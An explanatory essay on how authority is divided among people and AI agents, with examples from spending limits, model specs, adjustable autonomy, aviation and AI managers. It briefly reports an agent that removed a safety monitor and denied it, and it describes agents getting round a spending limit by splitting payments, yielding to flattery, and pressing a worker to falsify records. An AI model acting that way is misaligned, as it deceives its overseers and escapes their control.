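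The agent may also need separate permission to delegate. It might be good at buying cartons but poor at judging which other agents to trust with money, so the framework suggests that such an agent consult an outside verifier before it delegates. Reducing an agent's budget also doesn't reduce all of its authority. An agent with a limit of £0 can still write to the supplier and admit that the firm was at fault.

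### How developers write rank into models

Spending limits work from outside the model, through the software that releases the money. Developers also train models to give some people's instructions more weight than others'. Anthropic's main document for this is *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model, Claude, and which it uses directly in training.

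In the version that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude has three kinds of principal. Anthropic normally gets the most trust, followed by operators (the businesses that build products with Claude) and then the users of those products. The order isn't strict, because users keep some protections that operators can't remove.

Suppose the firm, as operator, has told Claude never to pay a bill that doesn't match the delivery note. The carton supplier threatens to stop deliveries, and the clerk, who is a user, tells Claude to pay the full £4,800. The operator's rule outranks her request, so Claude should hold the payment. Even if the operator would prefer otherwise, Claude should also tell her that it can't help with this, so that she can take the problem to someone who can.

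OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that when two conflict the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. An encyclopedia article, *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, lists five levels, from highest to lowest: root rules, which nobody can override; system rules, which OpenAI sets; developers' instructions; users' instructions; and guidelines, which are defaults that can easily be overridden.

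In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to "roast" them, meaning to insult them for fun. The Model Spec's policy against abuse ranks below a user's instruction, so the model should generally go ahead. If the same user asks for help making a bomb, the model should refuse, because a hard safety limit ranks above any user. In both cases, the model should find the level of each instruction and follow the higher one.

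OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the previous one and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The new version also bars a model from getting round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, which matters a good deal for teams of agents. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to pay £6,000 should not ask two others to pay £3,000 each. But OpenAI moved the principle about controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it.

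Mowshowitz also contrasts the Model Spec, which relies mostly on principles and rules of action, with the constitution, which puts more emphasis on character. OpenAI (2025) combined the language of tools with the language of rank. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool" and also settled whose orders it should follow.

These rankings leave two problems for an employer. A ranking of developer, operator and user doesn't settle a dispute between the finance manager and the clerk, because both are users. The company that made the model is also at the top of the chain, above the firm's own finance director, and can change the rules without asking her.

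Training also does not guarantee that a model will keep to its place in the ranking. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI likewise admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, a week after disclosing that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A limit in the payment software holds even when the model ignores its place, so a careful firm would want both the training and the limit.

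### When to obey, ask, object, refuse or escalate

A good subordinate obeys an instruction that is clear, falls within its role and comes from someone with the authority to give it, even when the subordinate would have chosen differently. If a clerk wants invoices in alphabetical order, for example, the agent should put them in that order.

An agent should ask when an instruction has two plausible readings with different results. The new Model Spec tells the model to cover both readings where it can, and to check when the person might not endorse the request on reflection. If a clerk writes "pay the carton people" and the firm has two carton suppliers, the agent can prepare both payments, but it needs an answer before releasing either.

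An AI agent can reasonably object to an instruction that a person has the right to give but may regret. OpenAI's example is an angry email. The model can point out what the sender may have overlooked, but it should not act on its prediction of what they will decide as if they had already decided. If the sender has heard the warning and still wants to send the email, the model should send it.

An agent should refuse only instructions that cross a limit the person can't lift, such as a request to falsify a delivery note. It should decline and say so, but refusing doesn't entitle it to take other action, such as locking the clerk out of the system. Similarly, under the new Model Spec, a model should report disagreements and signs of its own misalignment but support people who want to correct it or shut it down. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks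 like a test, unless someone has told it otherwise.

An agent should escalate when a decision exceeds the authority of everyone involved, when two people of equal rank give conflicting orders, or when an important and irreversible task goes wrong. If a clerk's instruction looks suspicious, the agent should escalate to someone other than that clerk.

Agents that work at night also need a rule for what to do until someone replies. If a bill for cartons is disputed, the agent can hold the payment and carry on with the rest of its work. But holding the payment for an electricity bill on the last day before disconnection could do more harm than paying it, so the firm should decide in advance which bills the agent may pay while it waits.

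### Obedience and bad orders

One objection to this view is that obedient agents carry out bad orders as efficiently as good ones. The person whose authority they act on may be dishonest or mistaken. Tomašev and colleagues discuss a trustworthy agent that strictly follows malicious human instructions. They want agents to examine requests, ask for more context and sometimes refuse. They also want auditors to distinguish an agent's failure from a malicious order.

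That works only if the agent can recognise the harm. A manager who wants to steal from the firm could have one agent add a supplier, another approve the supplier's bank details and a third pay the bill, and each request would look ordinary. Firms usually guard against this by giving the steps to different people, so that a thief needs an accomplice. If one manager directs all three agents, the firm loses that protection, although its organisation chart still shows three separate roles. A rule that powers must trace back to a person is therefore too weak for some tasks, such as paying new suppliers, where they should trace back to two people.

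Giving agents more freedom to follow their own judgment would create a different danger. The Model Spec warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs. Most of the proposals above give an agent considerable freedom to decline and report, but very little to act against its instructions. This seems sensible in an office, where a delayed payment is usually easier to fix than a wrong one. It seems less suitable where doing nothing is dangerous, as it might be for an agent that controls a pump.

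### Roles without the right to stop the work

A chain of command can also fail because its job titles don't make authority clear. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) looks at teams of agents that do scientific research under titles such as "planner", "analyst" and "critic". These titles describe what an agent does but may not specify what it can decide. For example, a critic can find a serious flaw in an experiment but have no authority to stop it.

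Zheng and colleagues recommend assigning authority action by action. One team member may have authority to propose a step, another to carry it out, and others to approve, redirect, stop or escalate it. In their description of a system called AutoResearchClaw, AI agents may move from one stage of research to the next on their own, but a human researcher decides at set checkpoints whether the work continues. In another system, the Virtual Lab, an agent called the principal investigator directs the other agents' discussions, while a human researcher sets the objective and can redirect the inquiry.

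In the invoice office, the agent that checks bank details is a critic of this kind. If it can only warn the lead agent, the lead agent can pay anyway. The firm could fix this by having the payment software refuse any transfer that the checking agent hasn't cleared. Someone then needs the power to overrule the checking agent, or one false alarm could leave an honest supplier unpaid indefinitely. That person should probably be the finance manager, and the system should record each time she overrules the agent.

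A person can also hold a title without real authority. Zheng and colleagues argue that a person's approval is meaningful only if they can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation. If the finance manager sees only the lead agent's summary, the lead agent holds much of the real authority, and she may never learn that the checking agent objected. Objections should therefore reach her without passing through the lead agent. Reading them will take time, and Bara expects firms to grow less willing to spend it. As the AI improves, the checks become harder to justify to a team under pressure, and a missed error can do more damage.

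## The view that authority should move between people and AI with the task

A chain of command settles who can overrule the agent that checks bank details, but the person at the top may know least about the case. In the earlier example, a supplier's bank details changed overnight. The clerk knew the supplier had switched banks, but the finance manager, who outranks her, may not have known. If another supplier's details change a week later, the clerk may not know why either, but the agent might find that the request came from an email address the supplier has never used. The clerk can judge the first change better than the manager can, and the agent can judge the second better than either of them.

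Supporters of shifting authority would let the person or machine best placed at each moment decide, rather than start from a fixed ranking. Most of their evidence comes from robots, cars and aircraft, where people and machines have passed control back and forth for decades.

### What joint work demands

Authority can move safely only if team members can tell what the others are doing. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) defines "joint activity" as an extended set of actions by people who coordinate with one another, and gives four requirements for it. The participants must agree, often without saying so, to work together and to give notice before dropping out, which the paper calls the Basic Compact. They must also be able to predict one another's actions, redirect one another as conditions change, and maintain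 common ground, which is the knowledge and assumptions they share. In an army exercise that the researchers watched, a brigade commander called to check that a staff member had seen a new event on the shared display, because the display couldn't show who had noticed it.

An invoice agent breaks the Basic Compact if it fails to read a delivery note and leaves the file open without telling anyone. The clerk assumes the agent is handling the file, and the supplier goes unpaid.

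Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter such a compact, and that some future agents might be teammates only in the way a young child or a novice can be. This judgment is partly out of date, since language-model agents can follow a loosely worded request and describe their plans. Klein and colleagues also warned that a machine that adapts more is harder to predict, and that people may be reluctant to adjust to a system that keeps adjusting to them. This concern applies more strongly to language-model agents. If authority moves with the task, people must also predict who will hold it. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, therefore want designers to ensure from the beginning that people can see what a machine is doing and will do next, and can redirect it smoothly when they see a need.

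### Coactive design

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turn these demands into a method for engineers that starts from how team members depend on one another. Dependence is required when one member can't do a step alone, as when an agent without a telephone needs the clerk to ring the supplier. It is optional when a second member could make the step faster or more reliable. The agent can match June's invoices unaided, for example, but it would raise fewer false alarms if the clerk mentioned that this supplier always bills early in June. In their experience, good teams differ from great ones largely in how they handle optional dependence.

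The designer lists the steps of a task, notes who could perform each one and who could help, and works out what each member needs to observe, predict and direct. Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, drive a car and attach a hose to a spigot.

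At first the researchers tried to automate picking up the hose by replaying a recorded script of movements. This failed repeatedly, because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the operator could no longer check it either. They then let the operator preview each movement and pause, change, repeat or skip it. Over five hose runs the team used 50 of these scripts. Half ran without intervention and eight failed, but the team recovered from all eight. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. The other 1%, which moved individual joints, saved three of the five runs. A designer who gave each job to whichever of the operator or robot usually did it better might well have removed the control over individual joints.

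The team came first of 26, with 52 points against 39 for the runner-up. One contest can't show how much of this was due to the design method rather than the team's other strengths, such as the walking software it had worked hard on. The paper's criticism of shifting control is easier to assess. Johnson and colleagues had worked on such systems for years and found it hard to know what to adjust, when, and how a change would affect the rest of the team. Moving a decision from the agent to the clerk also changes what the agent has to show her and what she has to stop doing.

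### Matching authority to ability

A team that lets authority move needs some protection against its landing on a member who can't use it. Research on highly automated cars supplies a rule for this, which fits on one line:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Team members should have authority only over decisions they are able to handle, and should be held responsible only for what they have the authority to decide. Ability includes time, tools and information as well as skill. Control, meaning actual influence over what happens, should lie with a member who has enough ability and authority, and members who had more control should bear more of the responsibility.

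The rule explains what is wrong with two arrangements from the earlier sections. A clerk who has to approve 300 recommendations a day has the authority to reject any of them but not the time, so her authority exceeds her ability. A banker who must defend a loan decision that software made has responsibility without authority.

The same research separates authority over a task from authority to change who has it. In HAVEit, a European project on highly automated cars, the driver could shift control in either direction, while the car could usually only suggest a change. The car could take more control by itself if a crash was too close for the driver to react, or if the driver ignored a series of alarms. Even then the driver could override it, although an inattentive driver might not be fit to do so. The designers knew that allowing this override broke their own rule, but accepted it because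 the law required it. Before an office lets authority move, it has to decide whether the agent may take a case away from the clerk or only offer to.

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) use probability theory to defend letting the machine start a transfer of authority. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues connect control, ability, responsibility and authority to accountability, which matters more once several people and machines have held control in turn.

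### When an agent should ask, wait or act

Researchers use the term adjustable autonomy for software that changes its own degree of independence, handing a decision to someone else in some situations and taking it back in others. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe worked out the mathematics in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), after their own office software assistants had made embarrassing mistakes.

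Their system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user to give talks. The first version learned from each user's past choices when to decide and when to ask. If it asked and got no reply, it waited indefinitely, while the other people waited in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday acted alone. Tambe's Friday then cancelled a meeting with the division director and volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. Pynadath's reached the time limit and cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. One Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

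Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent shouldn't hand over a decision once and then stick rigidly to that choice. It should plan a sequence, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting, asking again and finally deciding. Each sequence has an expected value:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

Here P(t) is the probability density of getting a decision at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever has control at that time, and W(t) is what the team has lost by waiting until then. The agent chooses the sequence with the highest value after subtracting the penalty for any postponement.

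A simple case follows from this model. Suppose that a person answers at a steady rate of r per minute and that waiting costs w per minute. Her decision is worth H and the agent's own decision is worth A. If the agent waits for one more short moment of length Δt, the chance of an answer is r × Δt, and an answer is worth H − A more than acting now. The moment costs w × Δt. Waiting therefore pays only if

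r(H − A) > w.

The table uses illustrative values, with H = 10 and w = 0.5 throughout. An answer rate of 0.2 per minute means an average wait of five minutes, which was how long Electric Elves users took to reply at their desks. On a handheld device, they took an hour on average.

| Situation | r | A | r(H − A) | The agent should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk at her desk, disputed bill | 0.2 | 6 | 0.8 | Wait |
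| Clerk at her desk, nearly routine bill | 0.2 | 8 | 0.4 | Act |
| Clerk out of the office, disputed bill | 0.017 | 6 | 0.07 | Act |

In the first two rows, an average wait of five minutes lowers the value of asking the clerk from 10 to 7.5. The agent should ask the clerk when its own decision is worth less than 7.5.

As long as r and w stay the same, the time already spent waiting doesn't affect whether an agent should keep waiting. An agent that was right to ask is still right to wait after 20 minutes of silence, so a fixed time limit makes no sense. A limit becomes reasonable when the loss from each minute of waiting grows. If that loss starts at zero and rises by 0.1 every minute, an agent with A = 6 should wait for eight minutes, until the loss per minute reaches 0.8, and then decide for itself.

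In the table's last row, acting on a disputed bill is only the better of two poor options. The agent could instead ask the supplier for another day. Scerri and colleagues found that this kind of delay helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate. The extra day is wasted if the clerk is very unlikely to answer, and unnecessary if she is about to answer anyway.

Their tests also showed that Friday asked most often when rescheduling was moderately disruptive, because the right choice was then least clear. When rescheduling caused little disruption, Friday could do it without asking because a mistake did little harm. When rescheduling was very disruptive, it could safely leave the meeting alone.

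Ten people used the new version between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, the agents made at least half of the delays without human help. None of the four mistakes recurred. A new penalty stopped Friday from delaying a meeting more than three times, and users could forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. But some users began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting. The agents had gained some real authority over when people arrived, though nobody had formally given it to them.

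The researchers were among the users, and there was no comparison group, so this is decent evidence that the second version beat the first, but of little else. The model also assumed that a user who replied was right. Its answers depend on the values of H and A, and an agent that overrates itself will take too many decisions. In the example, an agent that is worth 6 but rates itself at 8 acts when it should wait, and loses 1.5 on average each time.

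### When both sides can take control

In a mixed-initiative system, the person and the machine can each take or give up control during a task. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, start from the principle that "the most capable agent should take control". In their system, a robot either drove itself to a point on a map or followed the operator's joypad. The operator could switch between these modes. So could software that compared the robot's motion with the expected motion from an expert planner, and it switched modes when the gap suggested that the operator or the robot was struggling.

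In simulation, this worked better than leaving all switching to the operator. The robot navigated better, and operators reported less workload and did better on a second task, in which they compared pictures of rotated objects. When Chiou and colleagues moved to a real robot in a realistic setting, however, the operator and the software came into conflict over control. Part of the problem is probably that the robot's motion is weak evidence of the operator's ability, since an operator who has slowed down to look at something can produce the same gap as one who is lost.

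Practice may reduce such conflicts. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, had 20 people search a simulated disaster site five times each. Half of them shared with the robot the power to switch, which made the robot "essentially a peer with equal authority". Their trust in the robot and sense of understanding it grew over the five runs. But they were also getting better at the task, and greater trust doesn't show that the robot switches at the right moments.

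### The Überlingen collision

A mid-air collision on the night of 1 July 2002 showed the danger of leaving it unclear whether a person's or a machine's instruction takes priority. A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that coordinates between aircraft so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. One Tupolev pilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided near the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

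The controller didn't know what instructions TCAS had given. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, whose instructions their operations manual treated as the more important protection, with TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS at once. Each crew had reason to trust the authority it followed, but the aircraft would have moved apart if both had followed TCAS.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, then stated explicitly that pilots must follow a TCAS order to climb or descend even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the crew has reported the order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

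This is a strict form of shifting authority, in which authority passes from the controller to a machine for well under a minute and then returns. The machine gets priority because it has more recent information and because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate their orders, which a controller and two crews can't do reliably in that time. But supporters of a chain of command can also fairly claim this remedy, because regulators decided beforehand who has priority in this one kind of emergency, and nobody in the cockpit now has to work out who is better placed. The invoice office's rule that someone must telephone a supplier before the agent pays into a new account works the same way, provided that nobody, including the manager, can order the payment released before the call.

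### People who take over late

Critics of shifting authority object that people are often unready to take control suddenly when automation fails, as the lumberjack effect suggests. *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (2012) calls this the out-of-the-loop problem and attributes it partly to drifting attention. Klein and colleagues describe how it can happen when ice forms on an aircraft's wing and the automation silently compensates until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew then takes over too late, or without knowing what the automation was correcting for, and the aircraft lurches.

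A dispute about who is in control can make matters worse. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) reports an experiment in which such a conflict led operators to persist with what they were doing and narrow their attention. If that is typical, an operator may hardly notice when a machine tries to hand back control in a crisis.

The objection also affects the calculation, because the value of the person's decision isn't fixed. Suppose the agent passes the clerk a dispute after 40 messages, with the supplier on the telephone. Her answer may now be worth 7 instead of 10. With r = 0.2 and A = 6, r(H − A) falls to 0.2, which is less than the waiting cost of 0.5, so the agent should keep the case. The clerk then handles fewer disputes and gets worse at them for lack of practice, so under the formula the agent keeps even more. Authority could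 shift to the agent this way without anyone choosing it. This seems more serious than a single rough handover, because each step looks sensible at the time.

Designers have partial answers. The HAVEit car gave up control only after clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as a hand moving the wheel or a foot on a pedal. If none came, it brought itself to a safe stop. An invoice agent could likewise keep responsibility for a file until the clerk has opened and accepted it, and hold the payment in the meantime. It could also warn her when a dispute is starting to exceed its abilities, although Klein and colleagues caution that alarms with fixed thresholds tend to go off too early or too late. To slow the drift, the firm could give the clerk some cases that the agent would handle slightly better, accepting slightly worse results so that she remains able to take over.

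These measures depend on being able to pause the task safely. A car can pull over and a payment can usually wait a day, but an aircraft in flight can't stop while its crew catches up. When a task can't be paused, a system that relies on a person to rescue it in the last few seconds is badly designed, whoever formally has authority.

### Language-model agents and robots

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, apply the argument to language-model agents. They want teams to combine clear roles with "role fluidity", so that members can exchange roles as the task changes, and they expect capable agents to flatten hierarchies by spreading expertise. They also say such agents can be awkward peers because they may be too accommodating and tell people what they want to hear, and because they can't take full responsibility for a decision.

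Equal authority could become meaningless if the invoice agent drops its fraud warning as soon as the clerk disagrees, because she is then deciding alone and the firm has lost the check it thought it had. The agent's lack of responsibility also creates a problem for the matching rule. When the agent decides a case and the clerk has to answer for it, her responsibility exceeds her authority. One solution might be to make the finance manager answer for the agent's cases, because she has authority over the rule that sends cases to the agent. She would then need to be able to change that rule and see how the agent's decisions turned out.

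A firm could also apply the waiting formula to such an agent. The firm's records would show how quickly the clerk replies and what late payment costs. The values of H and A are harder to find, because the firm can't be sure how a dispute handled by the agent would have gone with the clerk, or the reverse. It could randomly assign similar disputes to the clerk or the agent and compare the results. Most offices won't go to that trouble, but it would be better than relying on the agent's assessment of its own ability.

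Engineers who write specifications for robots have mostly settled on a mixture of shifting and fixed authority. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements from 14 sources, including standards from NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, and sorted them into six main categories. One covers who has authority during the work, which can change. Another covers the limits on those changes, with people keeping ultimate authority and the power to override. Under this arrangement, a robot may lead part of a job but can't change the limits. The categories also fitted 412 of 448 requirements from a second collection.

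For some machines, part of the control can't move to a person. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on groups of connected humanoid robots, lists people's ability to override the whole fleet among the signs of success. But a walking humanoid has to correct its balance continuously, and a command that arrives late over a network can make it fall. A supervisor can decide which shelf two robots should lift, or tell them to stop, but can't keep them upright. If the supervisor's override also shut off balance control, the robots could drop the shelf on the worker the override was meant to protect.

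## The view that AI agents can manage other agents and people

When a robot leads part of a job, people can usually override it. Supporters of AI management would give an agent lasting authority over people and other agents. In an invoice office, for example, the agent would set the clerks' deadlines and rate their work, and it might direct other agents in the same way.

People can accept that AI can manage without accepting that it should. The claim that it can manage means that an agent in charge would get work done about as well as a human manager, which trials can test. Whether it should manage also depends on what workers are owed and who gains from the arrangement. The forecasters who have done most to promote the idea of AI managers stop short of saying that such managers would be a good thing.

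### How software already manages people

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do managers' work, such as assigning, rating and disciplining workers. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, the practice began with ride-hailing and food delivery and then spread to professional work. The law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl calls this "the automation of management itself". The table shows how a typical system works in two industries.

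| Function | Ride-hailing app | Warehouse system |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning | Offers a trip to a nearby driver, who has seconds to accept | Sends a worker to a shelf through a handheld scanner |
| Informing | Gives the pick-up point and route | Shows the item and quantity |
| Monitoring | Tracks the driver's location and cancelled trips | Records the time of each scan |
| Evaluating | Averages passengers' ratings | Compares items per hour with a target |
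| Rewarding | Raises fares where drivers are scarce | May add a bonus for beating the target |
| Disciplining | May block a driver whose rating falls too low | Flags a slow worker for a warning |

Such systems are much worse at handling exceptions. A driver may get one star because roadworks made the passenger late, and the low rating still counts. A warehouse worker who stops to help an injured colleague leaves a suspicious gap between scans. *Current AI Challenges to the Future(s) of Work*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, quotes the writer Tom Slee, who calls a reputation system "the boss from hell" because it can fire people on a whim, with no appeal.

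*Is Your Boss Actually an Algorithm?* (Puranam, 2025) describes algorithmic management in an office. A software developer logs in to find a task list that an algorithm has ordered by deadline and her past performance. The system tracks her code and the time she spends on each task, and flags her when she falls behind the pace it predicted.

### What a language model adds

A manager built on a language model can hold a conversation, write policy and consider exceptions. Suppose a clerk misses a deadline because the warehouse is closed for stocktaking. Older software would count her work as late. A language-model manager could hear her explanation, check the warehouse's calendar, extend the deadline and write a rule for the next stocktaking.

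An agent at a San Francisco shop run by the start-up Andon Labs wrote the attendance policy and interviewed job applicants by phone, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. The agent writes in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that it makes dozens of routine decisions a day and asks its human board for help when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear.

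This flexibility can lead to unfair treatment. A persuasive clerk might talk a language model into ignoring a bad week, which a driver can't do with a rating system, while a quieter colleague with a better excuse gets a warning. Workers may also find it harder to know what the rules are if the language model can rewrite them.

### The functions of management

Assigning work is probably the management task that suits AI best, because software can compare everyone's skills and workload at once. *StaffPro* (2025) describes a language-model agent that assigns staff to tasks and profiles each worker from written feedback, including self-evaluations and colleagues' comments. Its tests used simulated workers, and a language model usually wrote the feedback from a list of attributes to which the researchers had added bias and random noise. Real colleagues may distort their feedback more cleverly,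 for example to hold back a rival.

Good managers also assign work to teach people. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents give junior staff tasks at the edge of their ability and gradually withdraw help. An agent set only to clear a queue of disputes would send them all to the clerk who handles them best, and her colleagues would never learn how.

An AI manager can keep each worker informed at any hour, which a person with 30 staff can't do. But its fluent explanations may be wrong, and a worker can't ignore a bad instruction from a boss as easily as bad advice from a tool.

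Software can easily monitor an extra worker. Jason Thatcher, an information-systems professor quoted in the University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026), sees a growing number of systems that oversee work, although people still tend to talk about AI as a tool. But software can track only work that leaves a record. If the clerk spends 20 minutes on the phone calming the carton supplier, the system may log that time as idle.

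Any evaluation based on those records has the same gap. An agent can at least apply the same standard to everyone, but workers adapt to whatever it measures. Lee and colleagues cite research on "work games", in which warehouse workers subvert the metrics while appearing to comply. For example, a clerk rated on how many files she closes would soon learn to pick the easy ones.

AI managers should be good at calculating rewards such as bonuses, but less good at giving recognition. Praise from a human manager matters partly because she could have withheld it and because her own superiors listen to her.

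A careful delegator would leave dismissal decisions to a person, even though an AI manager could apply a dismissal rule without favouritism. This is because a worker who loses her job can't easily undo the damage, and the firm can rarely find out whether she would have improved.

Language models have changed expectations of AI managers most in the handling of exceptions, but a good record on routine work is weak evidence that an agent will handle exceptions well. Lee and colleagues found that when AI directed work, it displaced the social structures through which people had negotiated and learned their jobs. A worker who needs an exception may then have no supervisor who knows her well enough to grant one.

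### Agents in charge of agents

Managing agents is simpler than managing people in several ways. A lead agent can read a full record of another agent's steps, and it can replace that agent without harming anyone's livelihood. It also doesn't have to consider bonuses or morale.

*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) describes an expensive model managing a cheaper one that fixes faults in software. The manager reads a description of the fault but can't open the code. In each of up to three rounds, it assigns up to three exploration tasks, reads the reports, and either asks for more or writes a plan. The worker model then changes the code. The manager reviews the change and can send it back, for up to three rounds. On the first attempt the worker has some freedom in how it follows the plan, but on later attempts it must follow the corrections exactly.

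Using an expensive model as the manager appeals to firms because they pay for it only when they need planning or judgement. The weakness, which human offices share, is that a manager that can't see the code depends on what the worker reports about it.

### AI-directed human labour

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes an economic argument for putting AI in charge of people. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to overtake people at mental work before robots can match them at physical work. In the meantime, they think, AI could direct human manual workers. The workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them and advise each one in real time. AI could also use the data to improve how whole factories run, and could coordinate large numbers of people on a complicated project by adjusting the plan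 as they work.

They estimate the possible gain in physical output by multiplying three factors:

2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12,

which they round to about 10. The first factor comes from studies suggesting that the very best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The second comes from the gap between top firms and average ones. The third assumes that people who used to do mental work move into manual jobs, so it isn't a gain from better management at all. Without it, the estimate is about 6.

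Even 6 looks high. The best workers may be stronger or more skilled with their hands, and spoken instructions can't transfer that. Top firms may also be ahead partly because they have better workers, in which case multiplying the two factors counts the same advantage twice. If AI direction makes workers only 1.3 times as productive, and the gain from better organisation is 1.7 (the bottom of the range Davidson and Hadshar derive from the studies they use), the total is about 2.2. That would still be a very large gain, enough to put strong pressure on firms to adopt AI direction.

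Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note and say they aren't claiming the change would necessarily be good, since higher productivity might come with less freedom. They think wages for physical work might rise, and that pay might become more equal because AI direction would make workers easier to substitute for one another. Workers who are easy to replace are also less able to refuse the camera.

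### Petersson's forecast

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, expects AI to run companies completely and to employ people, according to The Next Web. His firm tests agents by letting them operate real businesses. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a lead agent that directs other agents that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. When Andon Labs' café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers.

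Petersson estimated that AI is zero years from replacing people in a vending-machine business, perhaps two years at a company like Walmart and perhaps five in health care. Lichtenberg attributes these differences to regulation and the unpredictability of physical work, not to the AI's intelligence. But Petersson also said that agents do best in simple operations and get "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred requests at once. Managers spend much of their day handling competing requests, so this limitation matters more than his timeline allows for. He also has a business interest in the forecast, as Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page lists his firm under the slogan "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop".

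Petersson is more doubtful about whether AI should manage. In The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), he warns that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, he also complains that Anthropic's constitution for its models doesn't cover AI as an employer. His co-founder Axel Backlund told Moneywise that the shop is meant to let people form an opinion on whether this is "something we even want".

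### Whether an AI boss is an affront

Some people would object to an AI manager even if it performed perfectly, because they think nobody should have to obey something that can't answer for what it does. A human manager who unfairly dismisses a clerk may have to defend the decision to her, her colleagues and a tribunal. An AI agent can claim responsibility without having to answer to anyone in this way. The agent running Andon Labs' shop told Sherwood News that the store's success or failure was "on me", but it has no wages or career to lose.

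Workers' feelings don't settle whether AI agents can manage people. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that some workers at a shop managed by an AI agent found the experience "nauseating and disgusting", while one told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had. A worker may be comfortable under a manager that isn't required to explain its decisions, and still be entitled to an explanation when a decision goes against her.

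Supporters can reply that a person will be accountable for what the agent does. In the invoice office, the clerk could appeal the agent's decision to the finance director. But the appeal is a formality unless the director has time to examine the case and is willing to overturn the decision.

Supporters might also point out that people already follow rotas and traffic lights without feeling insulted. This seems a fair answer for assigning routine work. It is less convincing for evaluation and dismissal, which, unlike rotas and traffic lights, involve judging whether a particular person is good enough.

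Tomašev and colleagues want AI managers to respect the dignity of human labour and avoid making people feel micromanaged. They also worry that routing work through AI will weaken relationships between colleagues, and suggest sometimes giving tasks to groups or passing them through qualified human intermediaries. An intermediary would need the power to change an instruction, or she would be like a banker who has to explain a loan decision that software made.

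### Corruption and manipulation

An AI manager might also make its workers behave worse. *Bad machines corrupt good morals* (Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) describes four roles through which AI can influence people's ethical behaviour: role model, advisor, partner and delegate. *The corrupting influence of AI as a boss or Counterparty* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) adds the boss, which has coercive power over employees who usually have to deal with it. For example, an agent with a target for closed files could press the clerk to record the missing cartons as delivered.

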